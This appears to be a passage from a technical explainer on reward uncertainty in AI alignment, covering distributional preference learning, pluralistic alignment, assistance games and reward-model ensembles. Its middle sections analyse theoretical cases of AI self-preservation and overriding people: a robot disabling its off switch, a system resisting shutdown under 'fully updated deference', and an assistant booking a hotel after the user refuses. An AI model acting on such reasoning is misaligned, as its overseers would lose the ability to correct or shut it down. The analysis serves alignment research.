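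Other kinds of data can help. If each person votes only once, a population in which everyone is indifferent and one divided into two equal, determined camps both produce an even split. Asking each person twice could distinguish them, because only the indifferent people would often contradict themselves. The social choice survey reports that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, without such assumptions, identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more responses. Ratings avoid the problem in another way, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average rating, but they are useful only if one person's 4 means the same as another's.

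Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel, but a quick answer could just as well come from someone who didn't read closely. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate a person's reward from their attention and default biases. If attention varies between questions, a Bradley-Terry fit can reverse the true ranking.

### Learning a distribution from split votes

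Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. The spread of that distribution is meant to reflect hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

In the mean-and-variance version, a network outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for a normal distribution. The loss for a pair in which a rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

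$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^+)-\mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{s(y^+)^2+s(y^-)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If the preferred response has a mean lead of 1, the predicted chance of choosing it is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2. But a lead of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5 also gives 64%, so only comparisons with other responses can show whether a pair is divisive or just close. Fang and colleagues found that means and standard deviations trained this way remained strongly correlated until they added labels that fixed the scale.

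The categorical version uses $n$ evenly spaced utility values, ten in the experiments, and outputs a probability $p_i(y)$ for each. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_i(y^+)\,p_j(y^-)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $i>j$, one half if $i=j$ and 0 if $i<j$. This version can put half the probability at the bottom of the scale and half at the top, while a normal distribution has only one peak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a more flexible distribution and report that it becomes more multi-peaked as human disagreement grows.

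Both losses treat the utilities of the two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. In the aid example, independent draws from the true utilities would make the information win 28% of comparisons instead of 20%. So even with unlimited data, the distributions that best fit the votes would not be the true ones. The impossibility result also applies to this method, because a value of 10 and a value of 2 produce the same votes and therefore the same fitted distributions.

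To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in utility that the responses explain. If the mean utilities of the responses have a variance of 4, and the variance within each response's utility distribution averages 1, then $r^2$ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A lower value suggests more hidden context.

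### Tests on mixed objectives and real disagreement

The main experiment used a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differed enough for a reward model to predict which criterion applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They also measured how often each model's scores matched people's judgments of which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

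| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
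| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 0.01 quantile is the value that a response's utility has a 1% chance of falling below. When the categorical model was scored by this value, it made unsafe choices 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, but helpfulness accuracy fell by two points. Both distributional models did worse than the standard model when scored by their means, so the benefit came from using the spread of the distribution. Unsafe responses often scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gave them wide distributions.

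The difference between 25.1% and 13.4% is 22 of the 187 pairs. The researchers had also strengthened the conflict by relabelling the data, and they tested only the reward models' choices, without training a policy.

The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had a lower $r^2$ on the mixture than on either criterion alone, but the level also depends on the model. The mean-and-variance model's 0.53 on the mixture is the same value the categorical model had on the harmlessness data alone.

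The method did less well on ordinary disagreement between people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random pair that divided raters as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets. The original mean-and-variance loss scored 0.55 and 0.57, but it predicted individual judgments correctly only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for Bradley-Terry.

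Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on ties and on whether a preference was slight or strong, and by allowing correlation between the utilities of similar responses. The improved method matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and detected divided pairs with scores of 0.62 and 0.58. A model trained on the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings, available for one dataset, reached 0.65. Richer labels helped, but none of these models could reliably identify which responses divide people.

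A split vote is also weak evidence of a real difference in values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that with three raters, a two-to-one split may mean only that one of them misread the post. If three people share a view but each errs one time in five, they will split on 48% of questions. Some raters may have no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a rating reflects any stable preference before they ask how to combine preferences.

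### Whose preference should prevail?

Suppose developers solved all these measurement problems and knew that the aid information was worth 10 to a fifth of users and that withholding it was worth 1 to the rest. The case for giving it seems clear, because it helps those who need it far more than it inconveniences everyone else.

Now suppose that a fifth of users passionately want the assistant to praise their political party in every answer about elections, and the rest mildly prefer neutral answers. The utilities could be the same as before, but few people would think the passionate minority should get its way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous". Strong preferences deserve extra weight when they reflect need, but they can also reflect fanaticism, and a utility of 10 could represent either. Weighting preferences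 by strength also rewards people who exaggerate.

Comparing 10 with 1 also assumes that different people's utilities are measured in the same unit. If developers rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that everyone counts equally, the averages become 0.2 for giving the information and 0.8 for withholding it, which agrees with the majority. On the original scale, giving the information has the higher average whenever it is worth more than 4 to the poorer users. Choosing a scale is partly a judgment about fairness, so collecting more votes cannot settle it.

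Developers may also care about how benefits are distributed. The social choice survey compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first response higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

A wider distribution does not settle these questions. Giving the aid information has a mean utility of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4, while withholding it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A cautious rule that subtracts half the standard deviation gives scores of 0 and 0.6, which favors withholding. Caution worked well in the safety test because low utilities indicated harm, but the low utility of giving this information reflects only a minor annoyance to users who don't need it. A rule that minimizes the most anyone loses, compared with their preferred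 answer, would favor giving the information, since the largest loss is 1 if it is given and 10 if it is withheld. All these rules would produce the same results for the political example, because its distributions are the same. The spread shows that people differ, but not why or whose preference should count for more.

Comparisons can also exaggerate the conflict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) identifies an open question about what a combined preference measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. Most of the 80% might not object to a paragraph about the grant, but when they have to choose, their votes count against it. Asking whether each answer is acceptable would separate mild preferences from real objections.

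### Keeping more than one reward function

Developers can keep several reward functions instead of choosing a single winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a small, weighted set of functions that reproduces how raters split on each pair of responses. If 80% of raters prefer one response, functions with a total weight of about 0.8 should score it higher. The method needs the share of raters who preferred each response, but not their identities. The number of functions required grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where ε is the allowed mean squared error in those shares. In experiments, the sets matched the raters' splits better than the best possible single reward function.

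Many different sets of reward functions can match the same votes, so the functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Matching votes also leaves out how strongly people feel. Recording who made each judgment allows a more direct approach. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that represents each rater as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, and can fit the weights for a new person from very few comparisons. The method depends on rater records that developers may not keep or publish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that, since 2022, reports on major language models have included almost no information about annotators' backgrounds or training.

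*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways for a system to reflect a range of views. It can present several reasonable answers together, match the distribution of views in a population, or adapt to a particular perspective. In the aid example, matching the population would mean giving the information in a random 20% of conversations. Four in five of the students who need the grant would still not hear about it, so average utility would be only 1.04, compared with 0.8 from always withholding the information and 2.0 from always giving it. Adapting to each user would give everyone the answer they prefer and raise the average to 2.8, but only if the system knew which users needed the information.

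## What a system loses when it could still ask or defer

The college-admissions chatbot could ask users whether they need the grant information. Always giving the information scores 2.0 on average, while giving each user the answer they prefer scores 2.8. An honest reply to "Do you expect to need financial aid?" is therefore worth 0.8 per user, minus any penalty for the interruption. A system that has only the average score of each answer cannot calculate this gain.

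### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of after. If a question would reveal the utility $U(a)$ of every option $a$, its value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big].$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the result of choosing without it. The second can be computed from each option's mean alone, but the first depends on the whole distribution.

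*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob treats every utility from −40 to 60 as equally likely if it books, so booking is worth 10 on average. Not booking is worth 0. Rob could instead propose the hotel and let Alice decide. If she knows what the hotel is worth to her, she approves when its utility is positive, which happens 60% of the time and gives an average utility of 30. The other 40% of the time, she declines and gets 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

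The extra 8 points come from avoiding bad bookings, which have a 40% chance and an average loss of 20. If Rob has only the mean of the distribution, Rob treats the hotel as worth exactly 10, expects Alice to approve every time, and calculates that deferring is also worth 10. Rob then books without asking if asking would lose any points. With the full distribution, Rob would ask as long as asking lost fewer than 8 points.

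The same calculation applies to replies A and B, with mean rewards of 1.0 and 1.2 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. If the rewards are independent and normally distributed, picking B gives an expected reward of 1.2. Asking someone who knows which reply is better, and then sending that one, raises the expected reward to 1.91, a gain of 0.71. If B's standard deviation were also 0.2, asking would raise it only to 1.24, a gain of 0.04, even though both replies would have the same scores as before.

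Even when rewards are very uncertain, asking is useful only if the answer could change the system's choice. If reply B is certain to be one point better than reply A, the system should send B whatever the answer, even if nobody knows how good either reply is. To decide whether to ask, the system therefore needs to know how the rewards of its options are related, as well as how uncertain each one is.

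### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this reasoning to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their argument has five premises:

1. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.
2. Its goal is the person's utility, which is $U$ if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not.
3. The robot does not know $U$, but has a probability distribution over it.
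4. The person knows $U$ and allows the action exactly when $U \ge 0$.
5. Waiting costs nothing, and the person's decision is final.

Acting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the average of either:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

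Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It beats the next best choice by the smaller of two amounts, the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. In the hotel example these are 18 and 8, so waiting is better by 8. The robot gains by leaving its off switch alone even if it is highly confident in its plan.

The fourth premise makes the switch informative. If the switch were triggered by lightning, which is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, waiting would be worth only a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and the robot could always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

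A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then optimal only if the person never makes the wrong choice. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 10, and the person mistakenly blocks such actions 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so the robot should disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

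### People make mistakes

How much human error the argument can survive depends on how uncertain the system is. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Deferring is then worth $18(1-\varepsilon) - 8\varepsilon$, because each mistake either loses a good booking or lets a bad one through. This exceeds 10 as long as ε is below 31%. Neth considers a more confident Rob, which expects a utility between −10 and 90:

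| Rob's belief about the hotel | Book now | Defer, if Alice never errs | Error rate at which booking becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | Any above 0% |

At an error rate of 2%, the more confident Rob would book even after Alice says no, because her refusal lowers the expected utility of booking from 40 to about 3, which is still above zero. Neth uses this case to separate listening to Alice from deferring to her, which the original game combines. Listening never makes Rob worse off, because Rob can ignore what she says, but deferring means letting her decide. A system can therefore have good reason to ask people what they want and still override them.

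For a robot whose belief about $U$ is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of utility $U$, its slope $\pi'$ measures how closely the person's choices follow $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is uncertain and the person chooses well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

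Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Neth objects that whether the system defers then depends on its prior. The off-switch argument was attractive because designers would not have to specify the right reward function, but specifying the right prior over reward functions may be just as hard. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programming error in the set of possible rewards removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified module rather than on an entire prior being correct.

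In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it less confident than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value of what it did. The loss was larger when the system had more actions to choose from.

The person may also have no settled utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) agrees that a system must represent uncertainty to defer, but calls it unrealistic to describe human preferences by a single precise utility. For example, Alice might be unable to rank an expensive hotel near her meeting against a cheap one an hour away. Her "yes" or "no" would then carry less information than the game assumes.

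### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the available code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

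| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average in that row is −1. A user with version 2.0 should agree, so the expected payoff is 1. The pair can get 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks about new code. If the assistant never asks, the best it can get is 0.5. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking and sometimes defer, even though the user is perfectly rational.

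Telling the user more can restore deference. If the assistant can report which code it has, the user can make every decision correctly, and the payoff rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. When neither side does, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the best policy defer less often. Allowing limited communication can also reduce deference, although it never lowers the expected payoff under the best policy. Developers who measure only how often a system defers could therefore mistake a better arrangement for a worse one.

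### Fully updated deference

As a system learns what people want, it has less to gain from asking. This leads to an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference, described in an article of the same name on Arbital, a website about AI alignment.

Suppose people move to shut down a system that assigns probability one half to each of two goals they might have. The system's best compromise between the goals has a utility of 50. The people know which goal is right and would achieve 70 without the system, so shutting down looks better than acting now. But the system could also avoid being shut down, observe people until it learns which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could, for a utility of 100. If the system expects this, it has a reason to resist shutdown.

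If one of the two goals were correct, resisting would be the right choice by the people's own standards. But if they wanted something to which the system had assigned zero probability, no amount of observation would reveal it, and the system's plan might be worth nothing to them. Giving the system uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because it would eventually maximize the mean reward across the possibilities that remain, as if developers had given it a single score from the start.

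Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this point between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out everything better. He added that "keep observing" is an action the system should propose to people, who might object if, say, observing used scarce resources. He also argued that a small error in the final goal might do little harm, since a system that secures 99.9% of the achievable utility could still do far better than people would unaided. Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop learning before it is certain, once more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and that it can foresee this moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that, for any learning rule people now know how to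 write, the mean of the system's reward estimates at that moment would be far from what people value.

The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can write a prior that includes the truth, or something close to it. Neither answer is a reason to prefer the single score, because a system that keeps only the mean starts in the state that Yudkowsky fears an uncertain system will eventually reach. Reward uncertainty gives people a period in which the system benefits from their corrections, but that period may end before the system's goal is right.

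### Refusing free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet either condition. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update incorrectly may have good reason to refuse free information.

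An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse a free test. Suppose an agent values a gamble by taking the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. It can decline a bet and get 0, or accept and get +1 or −1 with equal probability. A free test is favourable 20% of the time. The bet succeeds 90% of the time after a favourable result and 40% of the time after an unfavourable one.

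Without the test, the agent values the bet at −1 + 0.5² × 2 = −0.5 and declines. After a favourable test it would value the bet at 0.62 and accept. So the plan to take the test has a 2% chance of −1, an 80% chance of 0 and an 18% chance of +1, and before the test the agent values it at

$$-1 + 0.98^2 + 0.18^2 \approx -0.007.$$

Declining without the test is worth 0, so the agent turns down free information that would have raised its expected utility by 0.16. Developers who build caution into a system's decisions could therefore weaken its reason to ask.

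These examples show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often systems would fail to defer. Neth argues that this shouldn't reassure us much, because misleading signals about preferences are common and a single irreversible action could be catastrophic. The safest conclusion is that uncertainty about the reward gives a system one reason to accept correction, and that the strength of this reason depends on the system's prior, the people supervising it and how it makes decisions.

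### Learning and acting as one problem

An assistance game extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a whole task. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the situation $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^R$ and parameters $\theta$ that only the person knows. The assistant looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, given what it has seen the person do. Questions, pauses and small experiments are then ordinary actions, which are worthwhile when what they reveal about $\theta$ improves later choices.

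A standard pipeline learns the reward first and then trains the policy. Passing the full posterior to the second stage would not help much if the policy still could not gather new evidence about the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for combining the two stages in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). As Garber and colleagues summarize it, a single policy that both learns the reward and acts on it can develop useful behaviour such as teaching and asking for information. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues add in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that RLHF usually rewards one highly rated reply at a time, which discourages a chatbot from asking clarifying questions that help later in the conversation.

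*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best joint behaviour in an assistance game is intractable in general. Early experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block that is 40% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average. The assistant may do better to wait and see what the player builds next.

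PPO, the standard training algorithm, learned almost nothing useful. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the player's next action and the probability of each block type at each location in the hidden plan. It then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

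In tests with a simulated player, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and reduced them to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

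The experiment shows that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain among an enormous number of goals. It does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping a distribution over those goals, because the researchers did not test an otherwise identical assistant that planned for a single best guess. They also did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when a human is acting at the same time. Wanting a particular house is also much simpler than wanting a good answer. For language models, the researchers suggest training an assistant in conversation with a second model that plays a user with a hidden task, and rewarding the assistant for completing the task. In programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

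### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers face the same kind of decision during training, because each new human judgment costs money. Suppose nobody has compared two kinds of answer, and every preference rate between them is equally plausible. One vote would move the estimated rate from 50% to 67%. If 1,000 earlier votes had split evenly, one more would move it to only 50.05%. A reward model that outputs one score per answer could give both kinds equal scores in either case before the extra vote.

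Active learning means choosing which examples to label based on what the model has yet to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, describes it as an experiment designed one step at a time under a limited budget. Developers can choose which comparison to label and sometimes who judges it. Some methods use classical optimal experimental design, and others simply pick the comparisons whose outcomes are most uncertain.

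Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways to choose. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, and an ensemble gave each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. A selection rule picked two responses, another language model judged them, and the researchers retrained the ensemble before the next batch. They then used the finished datasets in two ways, to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly on the comparisons. The table gives the improvement over the starting model for five of the rules. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks:

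| How the rule picks a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Highest and lowest in random draws from the ensemble's distribution | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Selecting 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons with either of the two rules that favor large gaps produced better fine-tuned models than using 60,000 random ones. For fine-tuning, picking the most uncertain pair was worse than picking at random. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the advantage of large gaps to a clearer training signal, since comparisons between similar answers are noisier. For the reward model, the most uncertain pairs did slightly better than random ones, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that the researchers treat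 as meaningful. Which comparisons are most useful to label therefore depends on how the labels will be used.

The last row complicates the case for uncertainty. Always pairing a large model's answer with a small model's gave the best fine-tuning result, and it requires neither an ensemble nor a judge. But it did much worse for the reward model and with two other fine-tuning algorithms. None of the nine rules chose pairs by the gap between mean scores alone, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from uncertainty rather than large gaps. The labels also came from a language model, and the comparisons that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for people.

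### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A system can also use uncertainty during policy training to decide when a fast model's score is good enough. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The fast model compares two responses at a time and estimates the difference in their rewards, which avoids differing zero points. It also calculates its uncertainty, which is higher for pairs less like its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

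The researchers chose a measure of epistemic uncertainty on purpose. When people are evenly divided over a familiar kind of pair, a stronger judge may have little to add. When the pair is unfamiliar, a judge that generalizes better can correct the score. To check that the measure picked out useful cases, they also sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

| Benchmark | Fast model only | Uncertain pairs sent to judge | Random pairs sent to judge | All pairs sent to judge |
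|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% sent) | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench (44.1% sent) | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the system got most of the judge's benefit from fewer than half the calls. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty still beat random routing when Xu and colleagues compared running times. In about 540 seconds, routing by uncertainty reached 90.6% and random routing reached 89.1%.

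They then trained policies with the combined system. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage from its differences with the other responses to the same prompt, so the judge's verdict can directly replace an uncertain difference. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate rose from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. Sending the judge a similar share of pairs chosen at random gave 28.5%.

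This gain is much smaller than the one in the accuracy tests and may be partly chance. In another run, sending 6.4% of pairs to the stronger judge at random lowered the win rate to 26.5%, although better judgments should not have made the policy worse. Routing also cannot correct errors that the fast model makes on pairs it treats as familiar, because those pairs never reach the judge.

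## Ways to estimate a distribution over rewards

Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge helps only if the fast model's uncertainty estimate identifies the right pairs. Computing the exact posterior over a neural network's weights is infeasible, so every practical method replaces it with something that takes less compute. Some methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, and others estimate how much people's judgments vary. A developer who needs the first can easily end up with the second, because both are reported as a standard deviation alongside a score.

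### Ensembles

A full ensemble repeats all of training for each member, ideally including pretraining, as Eisenstein's team did with its 25 models. The members' disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty from both the limited comparison data and the features each network happened to learn in pretraining. Ensembles that start every member from the same pretrained network take less compute, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that they capture only the uncertainty from limited comparison data.

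Full ensembles take a lot of memory even without repeated pretraining. Banerjee and colleagues report that one reward model with about two billion parameters takes 9.34 GB, so ten take roughly 90 GB. They instead gave a single network ten final layers, or heads. Each head turns the network's embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers, into its own score. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the whole ensemble takes about 9.34 GB.

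Adapters are a compromise between separate heads and separate models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and adds a pair of thin matrices to a layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, a rank-16 adapter has 65,536 parameters, 1.6% of the layer's 4.2 million. Unlike heads, adapters change the embedding, so ensemble members can learn different features, but each member needs a separate pass through the network.

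A head ensemble works as follows. The network computes an embedding once, and head $k$ turns it into a score $r_k(x,y)$. With $K$ heads, the reward estimate and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of the scores:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

The confidence bounds are $\bar r \pm c\,u$, where the developer chooses the multiplier $c$. Here are invented scores from five heads that roughly reproduce replies A and B:

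| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Bounds for c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Reply B | −1.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −2.8 to 5.2 |

*RewardUQ* turns these into bounds on the probability that one response is preferred by comparing the lowest plausible reward of one response with the highest plausible reward of the other. The means give B a 55% chance of being preferred, but the bounds run from about 1% to 99%. This calculation exaggerates the uncertainty when the heads' scores for the two responses rise and fall together. Subtracting A's score from B's within each head before taking the standard deviation avoids this.

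Heads trained on the same embeddings and data could all converge on one function. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to the training loss for moving each head's parameters away from their random starting values. The heads still move and end up agreeing where the comparisons determine the reward, but they stay near their different starting points and disagree where there is little evidence.

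### Noisy spreads and shared mistakes

An ensemble's variance is itself an estimate from a small sample. If the members' scores are normally distributed, Hahami and colleagues give its relative error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}},$$

which is about 71% for five members. It is still 32% for 20, and getting it down to 10% takes 201. If the true standard deviation for reply B is 2, five heads can easily report anything from 0.7 to 3.3, the range that covers 95% of samples. Optimization makes this worse. A system that looks for high scores with low variance will tend to find responses on which a few members happen to agree.

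More members reduce that noise but not the errors that all members share. Write member $k$'s score as

$$r_k = r + b + e_k,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all members and $e_k$ is the member's own error. The spread across members depends only on $e_k$. Suppose an embedding records an answer's length but not whether it repeats itself. Every head must then score a padded answer like a thorough one, and a thousand heads would agree on the wrong score. Independent pretraining can break this kind of agreement, but it does not help when the raters themselves favoured padded answers, because every member learns from their choices.

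In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from a single pretrained network, giving each member a new random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. They used the ensembles to choose which of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries to label. After 4,096 labels, none of their uncertainty-based rules for choosing comparisons did better than picking at random, although a similar method had worked in most of the robotics and Atari tasks in earlier research.

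To find out why, they trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and used it to label comparisons for new ensembles. This gave them the true probability of each label, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. It did, but only weakly: the rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to 13% of the variation. Yet the average of the members' predictions was well calibrated, so summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. An ensemble's average can therefore be well calibrated even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

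Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretrained network. They suggested that thousands of members might be enough, but this is doubtful because, by the formula above, the variance from 42 members already has a relative error of only 22%. They did not test separately pretrained members, but their explanation fits Eisenstein's later finding that members from different pretraining runs often choose different responses. Their experiments covered a single task and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

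### A Bayesian last layer

If only the reward model's last layer is treated as uncertain, a formula can replace the ensemble. A Bayesian linear head keeps the embedding $z$ fixed and scores a response as $r=\theta^\top z$. The prior on each weight in $\theta$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Training finds the most probable weights given the data by minimizing the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights.

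The Laplace approximation then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on those weights. Its width depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak. The matrix of curvatures is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{(y^+,y^-)} w\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top, \qquad w = p(1-p),$$

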